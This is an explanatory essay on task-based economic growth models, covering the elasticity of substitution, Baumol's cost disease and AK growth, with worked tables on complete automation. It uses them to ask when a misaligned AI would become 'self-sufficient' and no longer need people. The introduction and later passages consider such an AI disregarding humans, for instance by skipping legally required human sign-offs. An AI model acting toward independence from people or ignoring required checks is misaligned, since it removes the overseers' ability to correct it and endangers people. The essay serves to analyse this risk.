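# The jump at complete automation in task-based growth models, and whether it describes an AI that stops needing people

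## How economists model automation task by task

Task-based growth models treat production as a set of separate pieces of work, called tasks, and automation as machines taking over one task after another. The approach goes back to Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation, and much recent work on the economics of artificial intelligence builds on it.

Some of these models predict very different growth depending on whether automation is complete or nearly complete. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) compares two distant futures. In the first, machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks and people have to do the other 5% for ever. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. It would slow to the same rate if machines did 99% of tasks, and if people's skills never improved, it would eventually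 stop. In the second future, machines do everything and growth speeds up without limit.

AI safety researchers have a similar worry about AI that stops needing people. AI systems still need people to make chips, run power stations and repair whatever breaks, and until that changes, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) has a practical reason to keep people alive and working. If that need shrinks one task at a time, automating the last task might matter far more than automating all the earlier ones, as it does for growth. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could carry on if every human died. The growth models seem to explain how an AI might reach that point, but whether they do depends on their assumptions, starting with what counts as a task.

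### Tasks and the automation share

An imaginary bakery has ten tasks: ordering flour, weighing, mixing, kneading, shaping, baking, slicing, packing, delivering and serving customers. People's working time is labour. Ovens, mixers, vans, software and any AI the bakery runs are capital. If machines can do seven of the ten tasks, the automation share, written β, is 0.7, and the share that only people can do is 1 − β, or 0.3. Complete automation means β = 1. Economists usually imagine a continuous range of tasks instead of ten, so β can take any value from 0 to 1.

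Within a single task, people and machines can replace each other. A loaf sliced by a machine is as good as one sliced by a person. It is harder to replace one task with another, since a bakery that slices well but can't bake has no bread to sell. Jones and Tonetti stress that their model has both features, and most of what follows comes from the difficulty of replacing one task with another.

### How easily one task makes up for another

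The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this difficulty. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933, according to the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Applied to tasks, σ is the percentage by which a cost-cutting firm shifts its mix towards the cheaper task when the other becomes 1% more expensive relative to it. The firm cannot shift at all when σ is zero, and it shifts a lot when σ is high.

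Each task in the bakery is initially done at a level that supports 100 loaves a day. Machines then increase the output of nine of these tasks, while one worker continues to serve customers at the old pace.

If tasks cannot replace one another (σ = 0), the bakery still sells 100 loaves, and the extra dough goes to waste. If tasks can partly replace one another (σ between 0 and 1), the bakery gains something from the expansion, for instance because better packing and labelling leave the server less to explain. But each further expansion of the nine tasks adds less, and the total gain has a limit. If tasks easily replace one another (σ above 1), there is no limit, because the bakery can replace the counter with vending machines.

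The table puts numbers on this (own calculation, with equal weights on the ten tasks; output is in loaves or their equivalent in value).

| σ | Nine tasks grow 10-fold | Nine tasks grow 100-fold | Nine tasks grow without limit | Nine tasks grow 100-fold, the tenth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 526 | 917 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 794 | 6,310 | no limit | 0 |
| 2 | 868 | 8,281 | no limit | 8,100 |

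The rule behind the table is the "constant elasticity of substitution" formula, which takes a kind of average of the task levels X₁ to X₁₀:

Y = [(X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + X₁₀^((σ−1)/σ)) / 10]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 the formula turns into "the smallest of the ten", and at σ = 1 into the geometric mean.

An input is essential if output is zero without it. The last column shows that serving customers is essential whenever σ is 1 or less. A task is a weak link if its scarcity limits total output however plentiful the other tasks are. The column for unlimited growth shows that serving customers is a weak link only when σ is below 1.

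Output can depend on an input in two ways. It may be zero without the input, or it may be unable to grow past a certain point without more of it. At exactly σ = 1, only the first is true, so the bakery produces nothing without its server but can grow without limit even if she does no more work. For this reason, Irmen and Maussner's *Essential Inputs and Unbounded Output* treats the two properties as separate conditions on a production function. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Jones and Tonetti write that no factor is essential at σ = 1, by which they mean that none is a weak link. The distinction matters a good deal for whether an AI could survive without people.

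Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives several real examples of weak links: the supply chains that failed during Covid-19, the ASML machines that chip-making relies on, and the rubber O-ring seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The seal gave its name to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of production, according to the Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones also points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than computers had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

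Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They base this partly on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. That elasticity should be higher than σ because, when labour becomes more expensive, a firm can give whole tasks to machines as well as change its mix of tasks. They also look at the share of US business income going to information technology, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share should have gone up.

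This is decent evidence that σ has been below 1 on average. It is much weaker evidence about the last few tasks in a nearly automated economy. Firms might find ways around those tasks once everything else is almost free, or the last tasks might be the ones nobody can work around.

### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also affect prices and spending. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour rises steadily, and a nonprogressive sector, where it barely rises. His most extreme example of nonprogressive work is a horn quintet. A half-hour piece takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would not want it played faster.

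Wages in the two sectors have to rise at roughly the same rate, or the musicians would leave for the factories. In manufacturing, higher productivity offsets the higher wage, so the cost of each item stays the same, but in music nothing offsets it, and the cost of a concert rises without limit. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve slowly become relatively more expensive and, where people keep buying from them, take up a growing share of spending.

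Wages that rise together across sectors are enough to make concerts more expensive, but concerts take a rising share of spending only if demand holds up as their price rises. Baumol noted that fine hand-made pottery and the running of stately homes had become so expensive that they had nearly disappeared, while higher education had survived because families kept paying. In a task model, a σ below 1 keeps demand up, since production cannot do without the slow task. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) reports strong empirical support for the prediction that services keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. That finding supports the rise in prices more directly than the rise in the share of spending.

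Baumol also showed that if an economy keeps the outputs of its two sectors in fixed proportion, workers move into the nonprogressive sector and overall growth falls towards zero. Suppose that productivity grows at 2% a year in the progressive sector and not at all in the other, and that each sector starts with half of the workforce. His formula gives overall growth of 1% at first, 0.54% after fifty years and 0.24% after a hundred, by which time 88% of workers are in the nonprogressive sector (own calculation). *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this logic to automation, with automated tasks in place of the factories and the tasks left to people in place of the quintet.

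### Saving, machines and growth

Baumol ignored capital for simplicity. The automation models cannot, because their machines are themselves something the economy produces. They use a piece of bookkeeping that growth theory has relied on since the 1950s. Each year people save a fraction s of output Y and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital K wears out:

change in K = sY − δK

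Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, sY/K − δ. Trevor Swan's *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956) has the first term, sY/K. The growth rate depends on Y/K, the economy's output per unit of capital.

When people must do some of the tasks and σ is below 1, Y/K falls as the economy adds machines. Suppose the human tasks cap output at 1,000 units a year. With s at 20% and δ at 5%, the rates Jones and Tonetti use, saving can never exceed 200 units a year, which is just enough to replace the wear on a capital stock of 4,000. Beyond that point, machines wear out faster than the economy can replace them, so capital and output stop growing. An economy that saved more would reach a larger size, but it would still stop growing.

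Workers can raise the limit on output by moving to the tasks that machines don't do. If the bakery has ten workers, one for each task, and machines take over nine of the tasks, all ten workers can serve customers. The limit then rises from 100 loaves to 1,000, even with no substitution between tasks. Partial automation is therefore worth a great deal, and Aghion and colleagues describe it as making labour more effective by concentrating it on fewer tasks. But output remains limited as long as one task depends on a fixed number of people.

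If machines do every task, doubling the machines doubles the output, so Y = AK, where A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Y/K stays at A as capital accumulates instead of falling, and capital grows at sA − δ for as long as the economy keeps saving. Economists call this AK growth. With A at 0.4 and the same saving and wear as before, the economy grows at 3% a year indefinitely. If the machines also keep improving, A rises and growth accelerates, as in Jones and Tonetti's fully automated future.

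Complete automation removes the ceiling on growth, but AK growth still depends on how productive the machines are. With A at 0.2, the same economy would shrink by 1% a year, because its machines would wear out faster than it replaced them.

Machines may not need to do every task for growth to continue indefinitely. In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, Rebelo (1990) showed that perpetual growth requires only a "core" of capital goods that the economy can make without any direct or indirect use of inputs it cannot accumulate. His example of such an input is land, and human labour has the same role in the automation models. In Rebelo's basic two-sector economy, land is used to make consumer goods but not machines, and growth continues, with consumption rising more slowly than capital. Similarly, people could keep baking bread forever without limiting the growth of machines, provided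 that no human labour was needed to make the machines, or the machines that make those. This condition seems more relevant to an AI's independence than complete automation does, since an AI does not need bread. It is still demanding, because "indirect" use includes any human labour in the mines, power lines and repair crews that the factory depends on.

### What machines can do and what firms use them for

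So far the bakery has used machines wherever they work, but real firms also compare costs. Suppose a packing machine rents for $150 a day and packs 300 loaves, or 50 cents a loaf, while a worker earns $80 a day and packs 200, or 40 cents a loaf. The bakery keeps the worker, even though a machine could do the job. If the daily wage rises to $120, packing by hand costs 60 cents a loaf and the bakery switches to the machine. Jones and Tonetti build this comparison into their model. Aghion and colleagues instead assume that capital is plentiful enough for machines to do every task they can.

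β as defined above counts the tasks that machines *can* do, whereas Jones and Tonetti's β counts the tasks that firms actually give to machines. They estimate that theirs rose from 0.33 in 1950 to 0.81 in 2023 for US private business. To get these figures, they had a language model list tasks and label each one as automated or not. Their published instructions for the car industry allow only tasks that existed in 1950, so the estimate probably misses newer kinds of work.

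In their model, wages rise until machines are cheaper than people for every task they can do, so the gap between what machines can do and what they are used for eventually closes. It may close slowly, however. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists reasons why firms may leave a task with people even after AI can do it: the costs of checking the machine's work, assuring its quality, fitting it into existing systems and bearing legal liability for it.

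High employment is therefore weak evidence that the machines need people. Some of these costs would remain without people, since somebody or something would still have to catch the errors, but the cost of liability would disappear. A rule that a human must sign off on a delivery keeps a person in the job only while someone enforces it, and an AI that ignored the law could skip that task immediately.

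## What changes abruptly at complete automation and what does not

In the standard task model with σ below 1, automating the last task makes the economy's long-run growth rate jump, along with the output it would produce without people. The output it gets from the machines and workers it already has does not jump.

The model comes from Aghion and colleagues, who use it to describe the production of goods. It is small enough to work through in full, and nearly all its results follow from how thinly an economy spreads its machines and people over tasks.

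### From tasks to a production function

The model has a continuous range of equally important tasks. One unit of labour does one unit of any task, and one unit of capital does one unit of any task machines can do. Output equals A, the general level of technology, times the same kind of average of task levels as in the bakery table.

An extra unit of work is worth most where work is scarcest, so firms do best to spread their machines evenly over the automated tasks and their workers evenly over the others. With capital K and labour L, each automated task gets K/β units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Putting these amounts into the average gives

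Y = A[β(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In the first term, β appears once as the share of tasks and once as a divisor of K. Multiplying the two together leaves β^(1/σ), and the same step works for 1 − β:

Y = A[β^(1/σ) K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is much easier to read at σ = 0.5, the value that Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use in their simulations of the same model. The exponents then reduce to squares and reciprocals:

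Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

The two terms in the denominator measure the scarcity of machines and the scarcity of people. If either term is large, output is small, even if the other is tiny.

More automation moves the two terms in opposite directions. When β goes from 0.8 to 0.9, β² rises from 0.64 to 0.81 because the same machines must cover more tasks, and (1−β)² falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the same people concentrate on half as many tasks. Automation therefore makes labour more effective and dilutes capital, which Aghion and colleagues call surprising because one might expect the opposite.

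### Output from the machines and workers already there

An economy with A = 1, nine units of capital and one unit of labour produces 1 unit of output with no automation. The table shows what happens as β rises while capital and labour stay the same (own calculation, σ = 0.5).

| β | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output if workers do only human tasks | Output if workers may do any task |
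|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 11.25 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 20 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | none left | 9 | 10 |

Output climbs to 10 at β = 0.9 and stays there. Automating the last tenth of the tasks adds nothing.

The middle columns show why. Automation raises output because machines are plentiful and people are scarce. At β = 0.5, a human task gets 2 units of labour and an automated task gets 18 units of capital, so automating one more task greatly increases how much of it gets done. At β = 0.9, both kinds of task get 10 units, so automating another does not raise output.

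Aghion and colleagues give this in a footnote as the technical condition that automation raises output only if capital per automated task exceeds labour per human task, or K/β > L/(1 − β). This is equivalent to β < K/(K + L), or β < 0.9 here.

Past that point, the formula alone implies that output falls from 10 back to 9, because Aghion and colleagues keep the model simple by letting workers do only the tasks that machines cannot. At β = 0.95, each human task would have 20 units of labour, while each automated task would have fewer than 10 units of capital. A sensible firm would move some workers to the automated tasks. Korinek and Suh allow this, as do Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of such models. Every task then gets K + L units of work, and output is A(K + L) whatever the value of β.

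Output also levels off gradually. It rises by 0.7 between β = 0.8 and β = 0.85 and by 0.3 between β = 0.85 and β = 0.9, so the curve has no visible bend where the gains end.

How much an economy gains from automation in the short run therefore depends on how many machines it has. Korinek and Suh start their simulations from β = 0.608 and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, chosen so that workers receive 66% of income, roughly their current share. If machines in that economy could do every task tomorrow, output would make a one-off gain of about 31%, which is large but far from a growth explosion. The economy would already have all of that gain at β = 0.82 (both figures are own calculations).

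This result depends on assuming that firms can move capital freely from one task to another. In practice, an oven cannot be used to write contracts, so the short-run gain would probably be smaller until firms had built the right machines. The model also assumes that a unit of capital is exactly as productive as a unit of labour. If the machines for the last tasks were far better than people from the day they appeared, output would jump. But output would also jump if such machines took over a large group of tasks halfway through the process, so the jump would have little to do with automation being complete.

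Jones and Tonetti let the productivity of machines and people differ from task to task, and they also find no jump at the moment of automation. Firms in their model switch to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines keep improving faster than the people would have.

### The ceiling on output and the jump in long-run growth

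So far the number of machines has been fixed. Saving increases it over time, and the value of β then matters much more.

Suppose β stays below 1 for ever while capital grows without limit. In the formula for σ = 0.5, the machine term β²/K shrinks to nothing, but the labour term (1−β)²/L stays where it was. Output can therefore never exceed A·L/(1−β)². For any σ below 1, the ceiling is

A · L · (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

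With A = L = 1 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4 when machines do half the tasks, 100 when they do 90%, 10,000 when they do 99% and 1,000,000 when they do 99.9%.

Each of these large numbers is the product of two gains from the bakery example. At σ = 0.5, unlimited machines in nine of the ten tasks raised output tenfold. Moving the other nine workers to the counter multiplies it by ten again, which gives the ceiling of 100 for β = 0.9.

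Jones and Tonetti estimate how much US output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some of today's tasks and the freed workers did not move to other tasks. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by about 2% if these were the tasks that software does, which account for about 2% of GDP, and by 50% if they were all the work that people do with their minds, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP. Moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks would increase both gains.

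Growth must therefore end if A is constant. With saving at 20% and wear at 5% a year, as before, it ends when output per unit of capital has fallen to 0.25. Output then settles below the ceiling, at about 80 when β is 0.9, 7,500 when it is 0.99 and 750,000 when it is 0.999 (own calculation).

At β = 1, output is A(K + L), and the workers' contribution becomes negligible as machines accumulate. The economy then grows as in an AK model, at sA − δ, or 15% a year with these numbers. The long-run growth rate is therefore zero at β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, but 15% at β = 1.

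The result does not depend on a fixed saving rate. In Korinek and Suh's model, households choose how much to save, and they add machines until the return on one more only just covers wear and their own impatience to consume. When people must do some of the tasks, the return falls as machines accumulate, so households stop at a finite amount of capital. With Korinek and Suh's values, that amount is 89 units per unit of labour when β is 0.9 and about 8,900 when β is 0.99 (own calculation). When machines do every task, the return stays at A however many machines there are, so households keep adding them. The fully automated economy in the model ends up growing at 18% a year.

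If A is rising, the jump is larger still. Aghion and colleagues' first example of a growth explosion is an economy that has automated all of its tasks and whose technology improves at a steady rate g. Its output grows at

g + sA − δ

Since A rises exponentially, the growth rate does too. Suppose A starts at 0.4 and improves by 1% a year, with the same saving and wear as before. Growth is 4% a year at first, 9% after fifty years and almost 18% after a hundred (own calculation). Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which growth has no upper limit but output is finite at every date.

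Trammell and Korinek interpret A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, machines multiply like a population with a fixed birth rate, and if A keeps rising, the birth rate does too.

If people still do even 0.1% of tasks, the same improvement in A raises the ceiling by 1% a year, and in the long run output grows at that rate too. In this case, moving to complete automation changes steady growth into accelerating growth.

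### Unlimited time and complete automation

Output from a given stock of machines changes smoothly as β approaches 1, but the growth rate of output jumps. Both results are correct because they come from taking two limits in different orders.

The table gives output for various amounts of capital, still with σ = 0.5 and A = L = 1, and with workers free to do any task (own calculation, rounded).

| β | K = 9 | K = 1 million | K = 100 million | K without limit |
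|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 500,000 | 990,000 | 1 million |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 990,000 | 50 million | 100 million |
| 1 | 10 | 1 million | 100 million | no limit |

Each column of the table holds capital fixed as automation approaches completion. With a million units of capital, output rises from 100 to 9,900, then to 500,000, 990,000 and finally a million. When automation goes from 99.99% to 100%, the immediate increase in output is only about 1%.

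Reading along a row means fixing the automation share first and then letting capital grow. At β = 0.9999, raising capital from a million to 100 million raises output about fiftyfold, and adding more capital can at most double it again. At β = 1, output grows as fast as capital, however large capital becomes.

The growth rate depends on Y/K, which also differs between the two routes. If automation is complete before capital grows without limit, Y/K settles at A. If capital grows without limit while people still do some tasks, however few, Y/K falls to zero. The long-run growth rate is defined over unlimited time, so it always follows the second route when β is below 1.

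The table also shows how small the human share of tasks must be for automation to be nearly complete in effect. At σ = 0.5, the two scarcity terms are about equal when the human share is the square root of L/K. That share is 0.1% with a million units of capital and 0.01% with 100 million. The human share must therefore keep shrinking as the economy grows for automation to remain nearly complete in effect.

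The next table shows how long the difference takes to appear. It follows four economies that start with nine units of capital, then each year save 20% of output and lose 5% of their capital to wear (own calculation, rounded to two significant figures).

| Years | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 61 | 420 | 440 | 440 |
| 50 | 75 | 4,200 | 18,000 | 19,000 |
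| 100 | 79 | 7,200 | 620,000 | 34 million |
| No time limit | 80 | 7,500 | 750,000 | no limit |

All four economies start with the same output, because even the least automated one has enough automation that adding more would not raise output at the start. After 25 years, the economy with 99.9% of its tasks automated still has exactly the same output as the fully automated one, and after 50 years it is slightly behind. After 100 years, the fully automated economy is more than 50 times as large.

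These growth rates are much too high to be a forecast, because A = 1 was chosen for easy arithmetic. With slower growth, the paths would take longer to separate. But the pattern also appears in a richer model by Tom Davidson, in which AI takes over more tasks as developers train larger systems. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can do in that model. Without a cap, growth in world output peaks at 85% a year and never falls back below 10%. With a cap of 99%, it peaks at 81%, and double-digit growth lasts from 2037 to 2100. With a cap of 80%, it peaks at 44%, and the fast growth ends in 2052. A cap close to 100% hardly lowers the peak, but any cap eventually ends the fast growth.

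This fits Jones's view that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority" of weak links. Automating that many is enough for a boom that lasts for decades, and only growth that continues forever requires automating all of them. For most practical purposes the boom matters more, so the jump in the long-run growth rate is a poor guide to what people would notice as an economy approached complete automation.

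### Output without people

Output without people also jumps, and this jump does not depend on unlimited time.

If all labour disappears (L = 0), the labour term (1−β)²/L in the formula for σ = 0.5 becomes infinite for any β below 1, and output is zero. This is true whether people did half of the tasks or one in a million, and however many machines there are. At β = 1 there is no labour term, and output is AK. With A = 1 and a million units of capital, output without people is zero at β = 0.9999 and a million at β = 1.

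In the economy with nine units of capital, output with people stays at 10 as β rises from 0.9 to 1. Output without people is zero until the last task is automated, then jumps to 9. Production figures would not change when the economy stopped needing workers.

Similarly, Aghion and colleagues write that if some essential input to production cannot be automated, more automation may still speed up growth, but explosive growth without labour is not possible.

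Long-run growth and output without people need not jump together. Korinek and Suh include an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that other inputs can only partly replace. The return on machines then falls as they multiply, and with constant technology, growth ends even when machines do every task. Long-run growth therefore no longer jumps at complete automation, but output without people still does, because the machines can keep working the same land after everyone has left.

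Natural resources might not matter much for a long time. Trammell and Korinek point out that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, that this share is not rising noticeably, and that the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If land receives 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, their formula gives growth of 20% a year in a fully automated economy. Growth no longer accelerates, but it still jumps from the 1% a year that the economy would settle at if people had to do some of the tasks.

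Automation may be complete only in a "core" like Rebelo's. In Trammell and Korinek's version, machines alone make machines, but making consumer goods requires both machines and people. Without people, production of consumer goods would stop, but the stock of machines could keep growing at sA − δ, where s is now the share of machines used to make more machines. The jump in what machines can do alone could therefore come well before β reaches 1 for the economy as a whole.

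The contrast between zero and AK also obscures a smooth change in how many people the economy needs. Suppose the economy with a million units of capital is to produce 500,000, about half of what its machines could produce if they did everything. As a multiple of the starting workforce, the number of people it needs is about 8,400 at β = 0.9, 98 at β = 0.99, 1 at β = 0.999 and 0.01 at β = 0.9999 (own calculation). Each tenfold cut in the human share of tasks reduces the number of people needed by a factor of about 100.

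So the order of limits matters here too. Output is zero if everyone leaves while any human task remains, but it hardly changes if nearly everyone leaves after automation has come close enough to completion. At β = 0.99999, losing 99% of the workforce would reduce this economy's output by about 1%, and losing the remaining 1% would reduce it to zero (own calculation). In the model, the number of people the economy needs changes gradually as automation nears completion, but whether it needs any changes abruptly at completion.

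## How the threshold depends on the substitution between tasks

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, long-run growth and output without people both jump at complete automation. In Zeira's original model, σ is exactly 1. Growth can then rise without a jump, but output without people stays at zero until machines do every task.

### Zeira's model

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) wanted to explain why some countries stay so much richer than others. In his model, firms make a final product from many intermediate goods, and new machines let them produce those goods with less labour but more capital. These machines are worth buying only where wages are high, so only the more productive countries adopt them, which widens the gap between countries.

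*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) describes how automation leads to more automation. Workers in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, so their wages rise, and higher wages make the next machine worth buying.

Aghion and colleagues treat the intermediate goods as tasks and reduce the model to one line, here with β for the automation share and without a constant that makes no difference to growth:

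Y = A·K^β·L^(1−β)

A 1% increase in machines raises output by β%, and capital receives a share β of all income.

In the long run, output and the stock of machines grow at the same rate, since people turn a fixed fraction of output into machines. If technology improves at rate g and the number of workers stays the same, output grows at g plus β times its own growth rate, which works out at

g/(1 − β)

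Long-run growth is g divided by 1 − β because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. With g at 1% a year, long-run growth is 1.5% a year when β is one third, 10% when it is 0.9 and 100% when it is 0.99.

Growth therefore rises without bound before automation is complete, and automating the last tasks causes no jump. But growth would take a very long time to reach such rates. Suppose one economy has β at 0.99 and another is fully automated. Both start with a yearly output of 0.4 per unit of capital, save 20% of output, lose 5% of their capital to wear each year and improve their technology by 1% a year. Both grow at about 4% a year at first. After a hundred years, the first grows at 16% a year and the second at 18%. After two hundred years, the rates are 38% and 55% (own calculation).

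The feedback also depends on technological progress. If A is constant, g/(1 − β) is zero for every β below 1, and the economy stops growing at some finite size, as it does when σ is lower. With A = L = 1 and β = 0.9, output settles at about 6.8 million at σ = 1, compared with about 80 at σ = 0.5 (own calculation). Growth continues forever only at β = 1, so with constant technology the growth rate jumps even at σ = 1.

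Output without people jumps at β = 1 in either case. Without labour, L^(1−β) and therefore output are zero for any β below 1, but at β = 1 labour drops out of the formula and output is AK. Very few people would be enough to keep output above zero. At β = 0.99, cutting a workforce of four billion to one person would reduce output by about 20%, and losing that person would reduce it to zero (own calculation). One person could not do the remaining 1% of the world's tasks. Economists use this formula for economies with plenty of workers, and its implications for one worker or none are far outside the range they could test.

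The model also fits the past badly. At σ = 1, Jones and Tonetti's estimates of the automation share since 1950 would mean that labour's share of income fell from 67% to 19% and that long-run growth more than tripled for a given g (own calculation). In their data, labour's share fell only from 65% to 58%, and Aghion and colleagues point out that US growth was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Nakamura and Zeira themselves list the vanishing labour share as a shortcoming of the 1998 model.

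### When tasks easily replace one another

At σ = 2, the production function of the standard model becomes

Y = A[√(βK) + √((1−β)L)]²

Without people, the second term disappears and output is AβK. An economy that has automated half of its tasks can produce half as much without people as it could if machines did everything, and one that has automated 99% can produce 99% as much. Output without people rises in proportion to the share of tasks automated, so it does not jump when the last task is automated.

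Growth still has a threshold, but it comes earlier. As capital accumulates, output per unit of capital settles at Aβ instead of falling to zero, so capital keeps growing if sAβ is greater than δ. With A = 1, a saving rate (s) of 20% and depreciation (δ) of 5%, long-run growth is zero until β passes 0.25. It then rises gradually, to 5% a year at β = 0.5 and 15% at β = 1.

This threshold moves towards complete automation as tasks become harder to substitute for one another. It is β = 0.5 when σ is 1.5, 0.87 when σ is 1.1 and 0.986 when σ is 1.01 (own calculation). At σ = 1 it reaches β = 1, and growth jumps there instead of rising gradually.

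The same threshold determines whether the machines could sustain production without people. At σ = 2, capital without labour grows at exactly sAβ − δ. Below the threshold, an economy that lost its people would keep producing for a while, but its machines would wear out faster than it could replace them.

Nakamura and Zeira think σ has to be above 1. In their model the list of tasks keeps growing, and firms take on a new task only if it raises output. If a fixed workforce is spread evenly over the tasks, doubling the number of tasks doubles output at σ = 2 but cuts it to a quarter at σ = 0.5 (own calculation). Output falls at σ = 0.5 because the same people must cover twice as many essential tasks, so no firm would take on new ones.

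Jones and Tonetti accept that new tasks could easily lower output when σ is below 1. They avoid this by keeping the list of tasks fixed and treating new technologies as new ways of doing them. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

The disagreement may be partly about what a task is. Nakamura and Zeira's argument fits well when a new product can replace an old one, as a video call can replace a flight. But the flight itself needs both fuel and steering. Whether machines could run without people depends mostly on steps that are all needed, such as those in making a chip or keeping a power station running, and a σ below 1 seems much more plausible for these steps.

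### When tasks cannot replace one another

At σ = 0, output is A times K/β or L/(1−β), whichever is smaller. It can therefore never exceed

A·L/(1−β)

With no substitution between tasks, A = L = 1 and β = 0.9, the ceiling on output is 10. Nine units of capital are enough to reach it, and any more stand idle. Halving the human share of tasks doubles the ceiling. Some substitution also raises the ceiling, which at the same β is 27 when σ is 0.3, 100 when σ is 0.5 and 10 billion when σ is 0.9 (own calculation).

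The last row of the table shows complete automation, and the other rows show incomplete automation at different values of σ. The ceilings are for constant A, and the last row applies when machines are productive enough for their stock to grow (sA > δ).

| Automation and substitution | Ceiling on output | Long-run growth, A constant | Long-run growth, A rising at rate g | Output without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
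| β < 1, σ = 0 | A·L/(1−β) | 0 | g | 0 |
| β < 1, σ between 0 and 1 | A·L·(1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)) | 0 | g | 0 |
| β < 1, σ = 1 | none | 0 | g/(1−β) | 0 |
| β < 1, σ above 1 | none | sA·β^(1/(σ−1)) − δ, or 0 if that is negative | keeps accelerating | A·β^(1/(σ−1))·K |
| β = 1, any σ | none | sA − δ | keeps accelerating | AK |

### Infinitely productive machines and the workers they free

Jones and Tonetti's figures for infinitely productive machines come from a simple formula. If the tasks that the machines take over account for a share x of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

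(1/(1−x))^(σ/(1−σ))

For all cognitive work (x = 1/3), the gain is 50% at σ = 0.5 but 18% at their preferred σ of 0.3 (the formula gives closer to 19%). The gain is 14% at σ = 0.25 and 238% at σ = 0.75, and it has no limit at σ = 1.

If machines become infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks (x = 0.95), then 1/(1−x) is 20 and output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.3 that factor is about 3.6, which seems very small given the infinite productivity.

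The figure is so low partly because the freed workers stay idle in that calculation. If they move to the last 5% of tasks, as the bakery's workers moved to the counter, each of those tasks gets 20 times as much labour and output rises by another factor of 20. The total gain is then a factor of 20^(1/(1−σ)), or about 72 (own calculation from Jones and Tonetti's formula for the productivity of labour).

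Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let labour and other inputs move in this way, and they get the same 100-fold gain as the standard model at β = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. They add that assuming infinite productivity overstates the gain. If machines could supply only nine times each task's previous input, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

Whether workers can move between tasks matters more than the exact value of σ. At σ = 0, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks adds nothing if the workers stay where they are, but multiplies output by 20 if they move to the other 5% (own calculation). Moving takes time and may sometimes not work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A programmer could retrain as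 an electrician within a few years, but 20 people at one patient's bedside are not 20 times as useful as one. The 3.6-fold gain is therefore the better guide to the immediate effect, and the 72-fold gain is an upper limit on any later gain.

The larger figure is also relative to an economy where people do every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US workers had already concentrated on 19% of tasks by 2023. From there, infinitely productive machines in 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 8.5 if workers could move freely to the remaining tasks (own calculation, using labour's 58% share of income).

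### One missing task

A single task in a continuous range has no weight, just as a single point on a line has no width. If machines did every task except one, β would still be 1, and for any σ above 0 the formula would give an output of AK without people. The jump therefore comes when machines take over the last stretch of tasks, however narrow, even if one task is left over.

When the number of tasks is finite, a single undone task can stop all production. Suppose production consists of 100 equally important tasks and machines do 99 of them. At σ = 0.3, with every worker moved to the last task, output could reach about 720 times what the workers could produce without machines, but it would be zero without people (own calculation). Jones and Tonetti note in a footnote that their rule that output cannot exceed its weakest link strictly requires a finite number of tasks.

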